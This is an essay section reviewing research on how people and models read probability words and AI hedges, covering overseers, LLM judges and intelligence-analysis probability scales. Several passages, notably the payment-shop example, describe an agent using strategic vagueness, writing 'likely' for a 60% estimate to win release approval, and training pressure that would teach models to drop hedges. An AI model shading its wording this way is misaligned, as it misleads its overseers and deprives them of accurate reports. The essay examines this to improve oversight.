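People read different numbers into the same probability word. In *Words or Numbers?* (Bodenberger and Thommes, 2025), 149 British adults translated "likely" into anything from 25% to 100%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. People also differ in the words they choose. Wallsten and Budescu describe a 1988 experiment in which 20 people put the odds of 11 spinners into words and used 111 different phrases.

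Wallsten and colleagues asked each person for the lowest and highest probability that a phrase could stand for. The typical gap was about 10 percentage points for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible". In about half of the cases in the spinner experiment, the same person's use of a phrase varied more than its use varied between people.

Reviews tend to describe individuals as consistent in the numbers they attach to probability words. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several reviews that reach this conclusion and other studies that dispute it. Part of the dispute may be about what counts as consistent. Someone can answer "75%" every time a researcher asks what "likely" means and still use the word for a 60% chance on Monday and an 85% chance on Tuesday.

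If the meaning of probability words varies mainly between writers, an overseer who reads the same writer every day can learn that this one means, for example, 60% by "likely". There is some hope of this, since people agree more on the order of phrases than on their values. Vogel and colleagues mention a study in which British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked 23 expressions in much the same order but gave them considerably different numbers. But if a single writer's "likely" covers 25 percentage points, getting to know the writer won't narrow that range.

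People also underestimate how much these interpretations vary. Brun and Teigen (1988) asked doctors for a range that would include 90% of other doctors' interpretations of a phrase. On average, the ranges included less than 65%. A writer who believes that everyone understands "likely" the same way has little reason to add a number.

### What shifts the reading

The meaning of a probability word depends on the event and on who is speaking, and none of these figures account for either.

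Ulmer and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which people read the same expression as a higher probability when it described a frequent event than when it described a rare one. "A good chance of snow" should therefore suggest a higher number in December than in October. If "a good chance" could mean anything from 50% to 90%, it seems reasonable for readers to use what they know about snow to choose a number in that range. But the writer may have already taken the season into account, in which case the reader counts it twice.

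Weber and Hilton (1990) gave 85 students probability words about illnesses and side effects, some of them life-threatening. According to Ulmer and colleagues' summary of this experiment and two later ones, a word suggested a higher probability when the outcome was more severe, once the researchers allowed for how common the events were.

The pooled health studies found the opposite. Readers put a "common" severe event at 43% and a "common" mild one at 50%, and a "rare" severe event at 10% and a "rare" mild one at 14%. The most likely explanation is that readers know severe side effects are less common than mild ones, and this lowers their estimates more than severity raises them. The differences are modest, and for "rare" the margins of error overlap widely.

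Politeness is one possible explanation for the severity effect. Andreadis and colleagues mention a study in which polite speakers conveyed lower risks than blunter ones did, and readers may correct for this. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) argued that when a doctor says a patient will "possibly" go deaf, the patient may hear tact rather than doubt, and conclude that the danger is greater than the word suggests. A mild condition calls for less tact, so "possibly" keeps its ordinary meaning. Speakers who really are unsure can be misunderstood because the same correction applies to them.

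Phrases also point in a direction. "There is a chance that refunds will work" and "It is doubtful that refunds will work" could both describe a probability of 30%, but the first draws attention to success and the second to failure. Budescu, Karelitz and Wallsten (2003), in *Predicting the directionality of probability words from their membership functions*, credit Teigen and Brun with suggesting that most probability phrases are either positive or negative in this way, apart from any number they imply. In Teigen and Brun's best-known test, most people advised a friend to try a new migraine treatment when told there was "some possibility" it would help, but most did not when told this was "quite uncertain", although the two phrases stand for about the same probability.

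The effect doesn't appear everywhere. When Bodenberger and Thommes asked people to price a lottery ticket, those told that a win was "unlikely" named only a slightly lower price than those told "25%", and the difference could easily be due to chance. Negative wording may also do harm by making people's numerical readings less precise, as it did in earlier work cited in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*.

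An agent that avoids false statements could still exploit the direction of its wording without changing its estimate. "There is some chance that refunds will fail" and "It isn't certain that refunds will work" are equally hard to fault, but a supervisor might well act on one and ignore the other.

Finally, readers may interpret a probability word to fit what they want to be true. In an accounting experiment, Piercey (2009) found more motivated reasoning when people assessed probabilities in words than when they used numbers. Someone who wants to sign off a set of accounts can call a wider range of risks "low" than "10%" and still feel honest. The participants were making their own judgments, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how people read someone else's words. But the supervisor is in a similar position. If the release is already late, they can take "likely" to mean 85%, which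 they couldn't do if they had been told "60%".

Researchers who want a clean measurement try to keep readers' opinions out of it. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people judged 14 expressions attached to statements they could not verify, and were told to answer from the speaker's point of view. The averages came out in a consistent order. An overseer nearly always has an opinion about the claim and often a stake in it, so we should expect readings on the job to be worse than in a study like this.

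### Speaking in words and listening for numbers

People tend to prefer expressing uncertainty in words but receiving it in numbers. Erev and Cohen (1990) called this the preference paradox, and Wallsten, Budescu and two colleagues found the same pattern in 1993.

Andreadis and colleagues cite a survey in which family doctors used numbers or charts in only 27% of the visits where they discussed a patient's risk of heart disease. Yet in 10 of the 12 samples of patients and other lay people in their review, a majority (54% to 95%) preferred numbers, alone or together with words. In the other two samples, narrow majorities (52% and 53%) preferred words.

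People have some innocent reasons for expressing probabilities in words, which come more easily, feel more natural and let speakers show that they aren't sure of the probability itself. Other reasons are closer to strategic vagueness. Bodenberger and Thommes cite research suggesting that speakers like words because a vague forecast doesn't damage their credibility when it turns out wrong. The two motives are hard to tell apart from preferences alone, since a forecaster who finds "likely" more natural also benefits from its vagueness.

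A language model learns from text written by people who prefer to express uncertainty in words rather than numbers, so we would expect it to share that preference even if its training had never rewarded it. This is another reason to compare a model with a differently trained copy of itself before calling its use of "likely" strategic.

### The case for words

Wallsten and Budescu are the most persuasive defenders of probability words, partly because they spent years measuring how vague those words are. They don't accept decision theorists' usual advice that numbers are always better.

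Their argument begins with three things that can each be precise or vague: the event, the uncertainty about it, and the way a speaker expresses that uncertainty. "The temperature at noon will be above 75°F" is a precise event, and "it will be warm at noon" is a vague one. If the event is vague, the uncertainty about it must be vague too, and a precise number misrepresents that uncertainty. So "There is a good chance that it will be above 75°F" is sensible, but "There is a 70% chance that it will be warm" is more precise than the event allows.

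A word can also convey roughly where a probability lies, how imprecise the estimate is, and hint at which values in the range are more plausible, while a single number conveys only where the probability lies. A supervisor who reads "likely" can tell that the agent isn't working from a table of past failures, but one who reads "70%" might think that it is.

There are two decent replies. One is that a numerical estimate can be a range. "Between 60% and 80%" shows both where the estimate lies and how imprecise it is, as Wallsten and Budescu themselves point out. The range doesn't show which end is more plausible or why, but the agent can add a sentence about that, such as "I couldn't test refunds". Words convey reasons well, and a writer can use them alongside a numerical probability.

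The other reply is that an overseer eventually has to act. Wallsten and Budescu accept that people can hold imprecise opinions but say they can't take imprecise actions. The overseer has to decide whether "likely" is above or below the threshold for releasing the code, and will choose a number for it if the agent doesn't.

Numbers aren't perfectly clear either. Wallsten and Budescu describe studies in which people interpreted numerical probabilities imprecisely and in ways that depended on context. In another study they cite, people used the same number for a range of probabilities, as they did with phrases, though to a smaller extent.

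### What people do with each

Most of these studies measure what people think a phrase means, but Bodenberger and Thommes used lottery tickets to test what people do after reading one. Each of 200 people drew a ticket that would pay 200 pence or nothing. Of these people, 149 saw the chance of winning described by a phrase from the climate panel's reports, and the other 51 saw it as a number. Everyone then named the lowest price they would accept for their ticket.

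The experiment gave sellers a reason to name an honest minimum price. A computer made a random offer between 0 and 200 pence, and the seller sold the ticket at that price if it was above their minimum. A seller who values a ticket at 150 pence but asks for 170 will miss an offer of 160. If they ask for 130, they may have to sell at 140.

| Chance of winning | Average payout of such a ticket | Average price with the number | Average price with the phrase |
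|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, "exceptionally unlikely" | 2p | 75p | 76p |
| 25%, "unlikely" | 50p | 98p | 89p |
| 50%, "about as likely as not" | 100p | 120p | 109p |
| 75%, "likely" | 150p | 154p | 140p |
| 99%, "virtually certain" | 198p | 173p | 163p |

From 50% upwards, people put a lower price on a ticket when its probability was given as a phrase instead of a number. This could be partly because they read the phrases as lower numbers; their median for "likely", for instance, was 70% rather than 75%. But the 61 people who read "likely" as 75% to 80% still asked for 23 pence less than the people who had seen "75%", after Bodenberger and Thommes adjusted for age, sex and a few other differences.

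They seem to have disliked not knowing whether their reading was right. Psychologists call this ambiguity aversion, and it costs money. If "likely" could equally well mean 60% or 90%, the chance of winning still averages 75%, so the ticket is still worth 150 pence on average.

This is one experiment, and the group that saw numbers was small. Before the adjustment, none of the differences met the usual 5% standard of significance. The adjusted figure of 23 pence has a standard error of 10, so the true effect could be much smaller or much larger. Words also did not always make people less rational. At 50%, people who saw the phrase priced the ticket closer to its average payout than people who saw the number did.

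If the result holds for overseers, an agent's honest "likely" may lead a supervisor to hold back work that they would have released if told "75%", even when they understand the word exactly as the agent meant it.

Probability words also make it harder to combine several estimates, a problem that *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* (Mandel, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) examines. Suppose the agent reports that refunds will likely work and that subscriptions will likely work. If "likely" means 60% for each, and the two are independent, the chance that both work is 36%. At 75% each it is 56%, and at 85% it is 72%. A supervisor who sees "likely" twice could easily conclude that the whole release will likely work, which is true only if each probability is near the top of that range.

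### One word on either side of a threshold

Suppose the shop gains 1 unit from releasing a harmless change and loses 3 from releasing one that makes payments fail. By the break-even formula, the supervisor should release a change only if the chance that no payment will fail is above 75%. The agent puts that chance at 60% and writes, "It is likely that no payment will fail in the first week because of this change."

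This choice of word is within normal usage, since at least one person in ten in the quiz put "likely" at 60% or lower. But the supervisor sees only the word, and in a 1982 study by Beyth-Marom, the middle half of readings of "likely" ran from 55% to 85%. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reuses that study's figures.

A supervisor who reads the agent's wording as 55% holds the change back, which is the right decision if the agent's 60% estimate is correct. One who reads it as 85% releases the change and expects to gain 0.85 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.4, but the expected result under the agent's estimate is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6.

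If 30 shops each had such a change and its own supervisor, and the supervisors' readings were spread evenly from 55% to 85%, ten supervisors would release the change, and about four of those releases would make payments fail. The result would probably be worse with readers like those in the quiz, because at least half of them put "likely" at 75% or higher. Supervisors can also read the word too low. If the agent is 85% sure and writes "likely", every supervisor who reads it as 60% gives up an expected gain of 0.4.

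If the agent had written "60%", all 30 supervisors would have held the change back. An agent rewarded for each released change therefore gets more reward by writing "likely", and training could teach it to do that without ever rewarding a false statement. When payments do fail, anyone who checks the record will find the word "likely", which many people use to mean 60%.

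## How human and machine overseers act on an AI's hedges

A supervisor who reads "likely" in an AI's answer judges how probable the answer is and decides whether to rely on it, check it or ignore it. Experiments on how people act on an AI's hedges are fairly recent, and most use quiz questions.

### Right answers and wrong answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 American crowd workers eight yes-or-no questions about medicine that most lay people couldn't answer. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the questions. For one group, it never hedged. For the other two, a random half of its answers began with a hedge. One of these groups saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and the other impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). Everyone could search the web.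 Here is how often people's final answers were correct.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| An AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

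Hedges made people rely less on both correct and wrong answers from the AI, but reliance on wrong answers fell more. Hedged wrong answers still did harm, since people without any AI did better on the same questions.

Over all eight questions, people who saw no hedges agreed with the AI 80.9% of the time and were 63.9% accurate. In the first-person group, agreement was 74.8% and accuracy was 72.8%. The impersonal group fell in between, and its differences from the group without hedges could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have the stronger effect.

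For an overseer, though, the impersonal hedges may be more useful. They made a bigger difference between the hedged answers and the rest, which an overseer needs when deciding what to check. The first-person hedges seem to have made people warier of the whole system. People who saw them also did better on the system's unhedged errors and were less willing to use it again (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones). They were also more likely to attribute the doubt to the AI's own limitations. This reading is tentative because the split between right and wrong answers comes from an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error.

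The hedges had nothing to do with whether an answer was right, so it may seem odd that they helped at all. They helped because the AI was wrong half the time, and any reason to doubt it was useful. An impersonal hedge cost people 11.7 percentage points of accuracy when the AI was right and gained them 15.2 when it was wrong. If the AI is right a fraction a of the time, hedging every answer pays only when

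15.2 × (1 − a) > 11.7 × a,

which means when a is below about 57%. For first-person hedges the limit is about 74%. By these rough figures, an AI that is right 90% of the time would lower its users' accuracy by 9 points if it put an impersonal hedge on everything, and by 2 points with a first-person one. This assumes that people would react to a constant hedge as they did to an occasional one, when they would more likely start to ignore it.

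Kim and colleagues also asked the 186 people who had seen hedges why the AI used them. Most said the AI couldn't answer the question, for instance because it had found conflicting information. A few suspected something like strategic vagueness, including one who wrote that the AI hedged to escape responsibility if it turned out to be wrong.

### How much of the model's doubt reaches the reader

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They took answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and estimated each model's confidence from its token probabilities. In two experiments, 301 people each read 40 questions with a model's response and estimated the chance that the response was right.

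The models' probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is no better than chance. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. These readers were also generally too confident in the answers to multiple-choice questions. The models' internal states were a fairly good guide to which answers to doubt, but the explanations conveyed little of that information.

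In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", at three different lengths. The shortest responses gave only the answer and the hedge, in about nine words, and the longest ran to a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5. Readers were more confident when the hedge expressed more certainty, but also when the response was longer, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (their AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare hedge). An agent could therefore make its supervisor trust its answers more by writing longer explanations.

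Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the hedge matched the model's confidence. In those cases, readers' estimates were closer to the truth, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

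Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps little if you don't have a better one. Unlike these participants, the shop's supervisor can hold the change back until someone has tested it. A faithful hedge should therefore be more useful to an overseer who can delay than to one who must answer at once.

### What people learn from an agent's record

Supervisors eventually learn whether an agent's claims were right. Zhou and colleagues, who also tested the reward model that marked down "I think", imitated this in a game. Players saw a question about an obscure capital city and an AI's answer. They won a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing if they chose to look up the answer instead.

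In a first version without feedback, 25 people saw only the opening words of each answer. They relied on answers that began with phrases like "I'm certain it's" nearly 90% of the time, and on those with plain openings like "The answer is" about as often. They chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers. So people treat an unhedged answer as a confident one, which is worrying if most of a model's errors are unhedged.

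Three new groups of 25 then played 50 rounds and learned the result of each. In the first group, the AI hedged only its wrong answers, and players made the right choice 97% of the time. In the second, the AI sounded certain about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. In the third, it hedged five right ones.

| What the AI did in the early rounds | Right choices in those rounds | Right choices in the later rounds |
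|---|---|---|
| Sounded certain about some wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Hedged some right answers | 66% | 98% |

Needless hedges did more harm than false certainty at first, but players recovered completely once the hedges became accurate. Players who had seen false certainty never quite recovered, and even relied on hedged answers more often than people in the version without feedback (9% against 3%), although every hedged answer they saw was wrong. The groups were small and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of players, so the direction of these results is more reliable than the exact figures.

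None of these experiments put the same hedge on every answer. The closest evidence on what happens when hedging is normal comes from *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025). Japanese speakers tend to hedge more than English speakers, and models show the same difference. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to mark its certainty, 59% of the markers in its Japanese answers were weak ones like "I think", while 96% of the markers in its English answers were moderate or strong. For each of French, German and Japanese, 45 bilingual people then played a similar game in that language and in English.

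The same people relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues infer that hedges have less effect where hedging is common. That is plausible, but the Japanese speakers also relied more on confident answers in Japanese (78.9%, compared with 66.3% for English across all three groups), so part of the difference may come from greater trust in anything the AI wrote in Japanese. Either way, frequent hedging did not protect them from relying on wrong answers. GPT-4o was wrong in 14.9% of its confidently worded Japanese answers, so a reader would rely on an error in about 11.7% of such answers, compared with 7.5% in English.

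Where a warning appears also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty cues for single tokens, for the relations stated in an answer, and for the whole answer. Token-level cues made people agree with the AI more but didn't make them better at spotting its errors. Cues for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. With relation-level cues, people clicked fewer links and searched the web less, apparently because the detailed cues felt like a substitute for checking.

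### Quiz players and supervisors

Kim, Steyvers, Zhou and Rathi all recruited crowd workers, who had no stake in the answers beyond a small payment or a score in a game. Professionals who supervise an AI agent know the work, can ask the agent what it means by "likely", and will have to explain a failure to someone, which might make them take hedges more seriously. But they also read many reports under time pressure, which might make them skim. These experiments can't show which effect is larger. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, closer to the payment agent's case, in which a system highlighted the uncertain parts of the code it suggested.

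A more important gap for strategic vagueness is that all of these experiments on wording paired the hedge with a definite answer, such as "I'm not sure, but yes". People could agree with that answer or look it up. No participant saw a vague statement like "There may be some issues in certain cases". The finding that longer explanations raise confidence suggests that a page of such statements could be quite reassuring.

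### Models as graders

Many overseers of AI outputs are now models themselves. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether hedges affect their verdicts. It added hedges or confident phrases to 2,000 answers to factual questions without changing their content, and had five models grade each version against a reference answer. The next table shows how often two of the judges passed GPT-4's answers.

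| Judge | Right answer, plain → hedged | Wrong answer, plain → hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% → 47.8% | 53.2% → 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% → 91.8% | 32.1% → 23.8% |

Both judges passed hedged answers less often than plain ones, whether the answers were right or wrong. Suppose a model is 60% sure of its answer. With the smaller judge, a plain answer passes 0.6 × 0.950 + 0.4 × 0.532 = 78% of the time, and a hedged one passes 34% of the time. With the larger judge, a plain answer passes 70% of the time and a hedged one 65%. Hedging lowers the expected score at every level of confidence, so a model trained against either judge would learn to stop hedging, even when it was guessing.

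Human judges based their verdicts on whether the answer was correct. In a further test, the researchers added hedges to a stronger model's answers, and over 30% of the model judges' preferences switched to a weaker model. All five model judges are now old, and the larger ones were less sensitive to hedges, so current frontier models may well do better.

Judges that only look for mistakes create the opposite pressure, because they can give full marks to a vague report. A developer who uses both kinds of judge could end up with a model that never writes "I'm not sure, but refunds will fail" but still writes "some issues in certain cases".

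### The numbers models read into words

A model that monitors an agent also has to interpret words like "possible". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of 11 expressions stood for, ten times per expression. It compared their answers with the human averages that Mosteller and Youtz collected. The models put the expressions in the same order as people do, and gave almost the same probabilities for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

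Most of the other readings were higher than the human ones. "Possible" averaged about 51%, compared with 37% for people, and the models disagreed on it more than on any other word. The benchmark accounts for some of this gap, because the pooled health studies put "possible" at 43%. Weak evidence suggested that the models overshot more on negative words like "unlikely".

The same paper tested whether each model is self-consistent. It gave the model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stood for.

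| Model | Average gap between the first and second number |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 points |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20.7 points |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 26.8 points |

GPT-5.4-nano did worse than a model that ignored the word and always answered 50, which would average 25 points. Small models are the cheapest to run over thousands of agent reports, which makes them appealing as monitors. Asking models to explain their readings made most of them more consistent but increased the disagreement between models. It also produced some strange failures, as when OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b once gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how often that exact string of text would occur.

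A model can interpret words consistently and still read them differently from people. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared models with a survey of 123 people on 17 expressions of uncertainty. GPT-3.5 differed from people on 11 expressions and GPT-4 on 12, so the more capable model was no closer. GPT-4's median for "likely" differed from the human median by 15 points, but it matched people on "almost certain" and "about even".

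The surrounding text changed the readings too. When the sentence was about a "he" or a "she", the models' answers varied less than people's, and for some expressions the GPT models gave the same number every time. The choice of pronoun hardly mattered. Switching the prompt from English to Chinese made little difference for most expressions, but it changed the reading of "highly likely" by 10 points in both GPT models, and of "we doubt" by 65 points in GPT-3.5 and 40 in GPT-4. One possible reason for the larger shift is that a common Chinese verb for "doubt", *huaiyi*, can also mean "suspect", which nearly reverses the meaning.

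Tang and colleagues also tested how well GPT-4 turns data into words. One question listed the heights of 20 specimens and asked whether the next would "almost certainly", "likely", "maybe", "unlikely" or "almost certainly not" be below 99. Twelve of the 20 were below 99, which suggests a probability of about 60%. GPT-4 did better than chance on such questions, but it often kept the same phrase when the probability changed. A summarizing model that did the same would write "likely" two weeks in a row, even if the risk had doubled.

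A model's own opinion of a statement also affects how it reads a hedge. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* asked ten models to put a number on how sure a speaker was, based on the speaker's words. Seven gave broadly human-like numbers. But the models gave the same phrase a higher number when the statement was true than when it was false, and this bias was much larger than in people. Suppose the payment agent writes "It is possible that refunds will fail", and the monitor has only seen that every automated test passed. Because the monitor already believes refunds work, it may read "possible" as a small chance and discount the warning, even if the agent has information that the monitor lacks.

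A monitor could instead learn what each word is worth from the record of the model that uses it. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* proposes a method for this called VOCAL. It collects a model's hedged answers, checks which are right, and gives each word the value c that minimizes the average of

−z log c − (1 − z) log(1 − c),

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If "possible" is the only hedge in 100 answers and 80 of them are right, the best c is 0.8. Rare words borrow from words with similar meanings.

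The values people assign to these words are a decent start. They predicted which answers were right better than chance in seven of eight tests with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1; the exception was GPT-4o on school arithmetic, where they did worse than chance. With VOCAL's values, scoring a single answer was about as informative as using methods that need many repeated answers. Liu and Cohan found that a word's value shifts between tasks, so the shop would probably have to fit separate values for each kind of task. It would probably also have to refit them whenever the developer retrains the agent.

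### One hedge on its way to the supervisor

Suppose the agent estimates a 30% chance that refunds will fail. The shop should release a change only if that chance is below 25%, so this one should wait. The agent writes, "It is possible that refunds will fail." A second model, which summarizes reports for the supervisor, has seen that the tests passed and interprets "possible" as a small chance. It writes, "Refund failures are unlikely." The supervisor takes "unlikely" to mean 20%, as the typical person in the online quiz did, and releases the change.

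The supervisor expects to gain 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2, but by the agent's estimate the expected result is 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2.

Researchers have measured something close to each link in this chain, but with other materials.

| Link | Closest measurement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| From the agent's confidence to its words | Liu and Cohan | An agent's reports on its own work |
| From those words to the second model's reading | *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*; *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty* | Whole reports, rather than single words and statements |
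| From that reading to the summary | *From 'May' to 'Is'*, on certainty lost or added in rewriting | Summaries of agents' reports |
| From the summary to the supervisor's estimate | Steyvers and colleagues | Professionals, and text that another model has condensed |
| From the estimate to a decision | Kim and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues | Decisions with real costs, such as a release |

None of these studies tracks a single hedge from the first model's report, through the second model's summary, to the supervisor. The errors could cancel if the second model overestimated the probability meant by "possible" and the supervisor then underestimated the probability meant by the summary. They could also add up, and measuring each step separately can't show which happens more often. The shop could find out by giving the second model reports about past changes whose failure rates are known, then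 comparing those rates with the estimates its supervisors give after reading the summaries.

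## Standard probability terms in intelligence analysis

The shop could prevent some of these misreadings by defining "possible" and "unlikely" in advance. American intelligence officers have been trying to do this since the 1950s, when some of them found they had been approving the same reports with very different odds in mind.

### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies told policymakers that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for such estimates, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was surprised, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

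In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent describes asking the rest of the board what odds they had meant by "serious possibility." Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. About twenty experts had worked on the text and a committee of senior officials had approved it, apparently without anyone noticing the disagreement. A phrase like "serious possibility" suits a committee because people who disagree can all accept it. A number would probably have started an argument, though nobody seems to have chosen the phrase to avoid one.

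Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table matching phrases to odds. They first assigned odds to 11 phrases, but this made finer distinctions than their evidence could support. They then started from the odds instead and kept only five levels between certainty and impossibility.

| Chance | Give or take about | Term |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 6 points | Almost certain |
| 75% | 12 points | Probable |
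| 50% | 10 points | Chances about even |
| 30% | 10 points | Probably not |
| 7% | 5 points | Almost certainly not |

The ranges leave gaps, such as 12% to 20%, and Kent didn't quite stick to them. He lists "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", but tells readers it means a chance of about one in four.

Sherman Kent gave "possible" no number because he wanted to keep it for events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. He banned "serious possibility" and all similar phrases. An analyst who writes "possible" in this sense admits to not knowing the odds, but adding "serious" lets the analyst hint at odds without having to defend them.

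Some colleagues liked the table, others laughed at it, and a few attacked it on principle. Kent called this last group "poets". They thought a writer on speculative matters could convey only a general impression, and that phrases like "may well" usefully suggested the odds where the evidence couldn't support "probably". Kent replied that this was a way to say something without saying it. But he conceded their best point, that many readers are poets too and won't notice a carefully chosen word. Rank was also a problem, because no drafter was going to tell the director of central intelligence that a phrase he had just written wasn't allowed.

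Kent also describes strategic vagueness. Analysts facing a difficult estimate, he writes, look for an expression that seems definite but "absolves us completely of the responsibility". They can't decline to estimate, because policymakers who hear that something is impossible to estimate will ask what the analysts are paid for. In the terms of the break-even formula, Kent's analysts face a penalty for saying "I don't know" but not for giving a vague answer.

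David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey published alongside Kent's article, suggests that the poets were too pessimistic about some words. In it, 240 analysts and 63 policy officers gave odds for common expressions. For "probably", 90% of the analysts and 86% of the policy officers were within 10 points of their group's most common answer. For "serious possibility", only about half were that close. One of the 303 respondents thought that none of the expressions should be given numbers, although people who objected to assigning numbers may not have replied.

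By then Kent had given up on an official vocabulary. In their introduction to a later reprint of his article, the editors write that his efforts to quantify such judgments "did not prevail".

### From the Iraq estimate to seven bands

The next serious attempt followed a much more damaging failure. In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had continuing programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The estimate included confidence levels for its judgments but didn't explain what they meant, according to a National Intelligence University paper released in 2024 by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies.

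That estimate and the September 11 attacks led Congress to pass a reform law in 2004. Among other things, the law called for reviews of whether intelligence reports expressed uncertainty properly. Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007, required analysts to state their confidence in each judgment and explain the basis for it. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the national estimates, published a list of probability terms in order of strength, but at first gave them no numbers.

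ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, the January 2015 revision of the directive, added numerical ranges for terms of likelihood. Analysts who express a likelihood must now use one of seven terms or its listed synonym, each with a set range. Britain has a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick, from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets standards for British analysts. The British ranges below are from PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

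| American term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
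| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Adjacent American bands share an endpoint, so a chance of exactly 20% could be "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The British bands have gaps between them, one of which contains 50%, so a British analyst has no term for an even chance. A 40% chance of a coup is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, and those two phrases could easily lead to different decisions.

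"Realistic possibility" is the kind of phrase Kent wanted to ban. According to PHIA's guidance, its terms are close to how an average reader understands them, but the typical person in the online quiz put "realistic possibility" at 60%.

Both countries also have rules against vagueness. The American directive directs analysts not to avoid difficult judgments in order to reduce the risk of being wrong, and to state the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome clearly enough for someone to assess them later. The British standards, in PHIA's *Common Analytical Standards* (2025), call for judgments that evidence could contradict, with a hypothesis, a probability term and a time frame. "There may be some issues in certain cases" would meet none of these requirements.

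Two later amendments to the American directive changed the role of the official who hears complaints about analysis and required annual training, but left the seven bands as ODNI issued them in 2015. As of April 2026, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed Directive 203, under a notice that its policies were under review to comply with "Executive direction". In July 2026, a list of the same name kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) still dated the directive to January 2015. The British government published its guidance on 24 March 2025, and PHIA's page showed no later update as of June 2026.

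### Whether analysts use the scale

Before 2015, many American judgments had no probability term. Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, counted how often 50 words appeared in the key judgments of estimates from the 1950s to the 2000s. "Will" was by far the most common, with more than 700 uses. Nearly everyone in Wark's survey had read "will" as 90% or more, so analysts seem to have used flat claims at least as readily as hedges.

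The most direct account of the years since 2015 comes from one former American analyst's memory. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, the analyst recalls writing or editing thousands of assessments, of which only a tiny percentage used the official framework. The analyst also says that analysts often use "likely" and "unlikely", which are both official terms. The complaint seems to be that they use the words without consulting the probability ranges.

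British analysts have the same written obligation. PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* expects everyone in the profession who does such work to use the yardstick. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which houses PHIA, says the profession has more than 1,700 analysts. Britain's Defence Intelligence has also explained the scale to the public, because it uses terms like "realistic possibility" in its updates on the war in Ukraine. These sources don't show how often analysts follow the scale. In a recent experiment on visual ways to show uncertainty, intelligence analysts did not fully comply with the existing scales.

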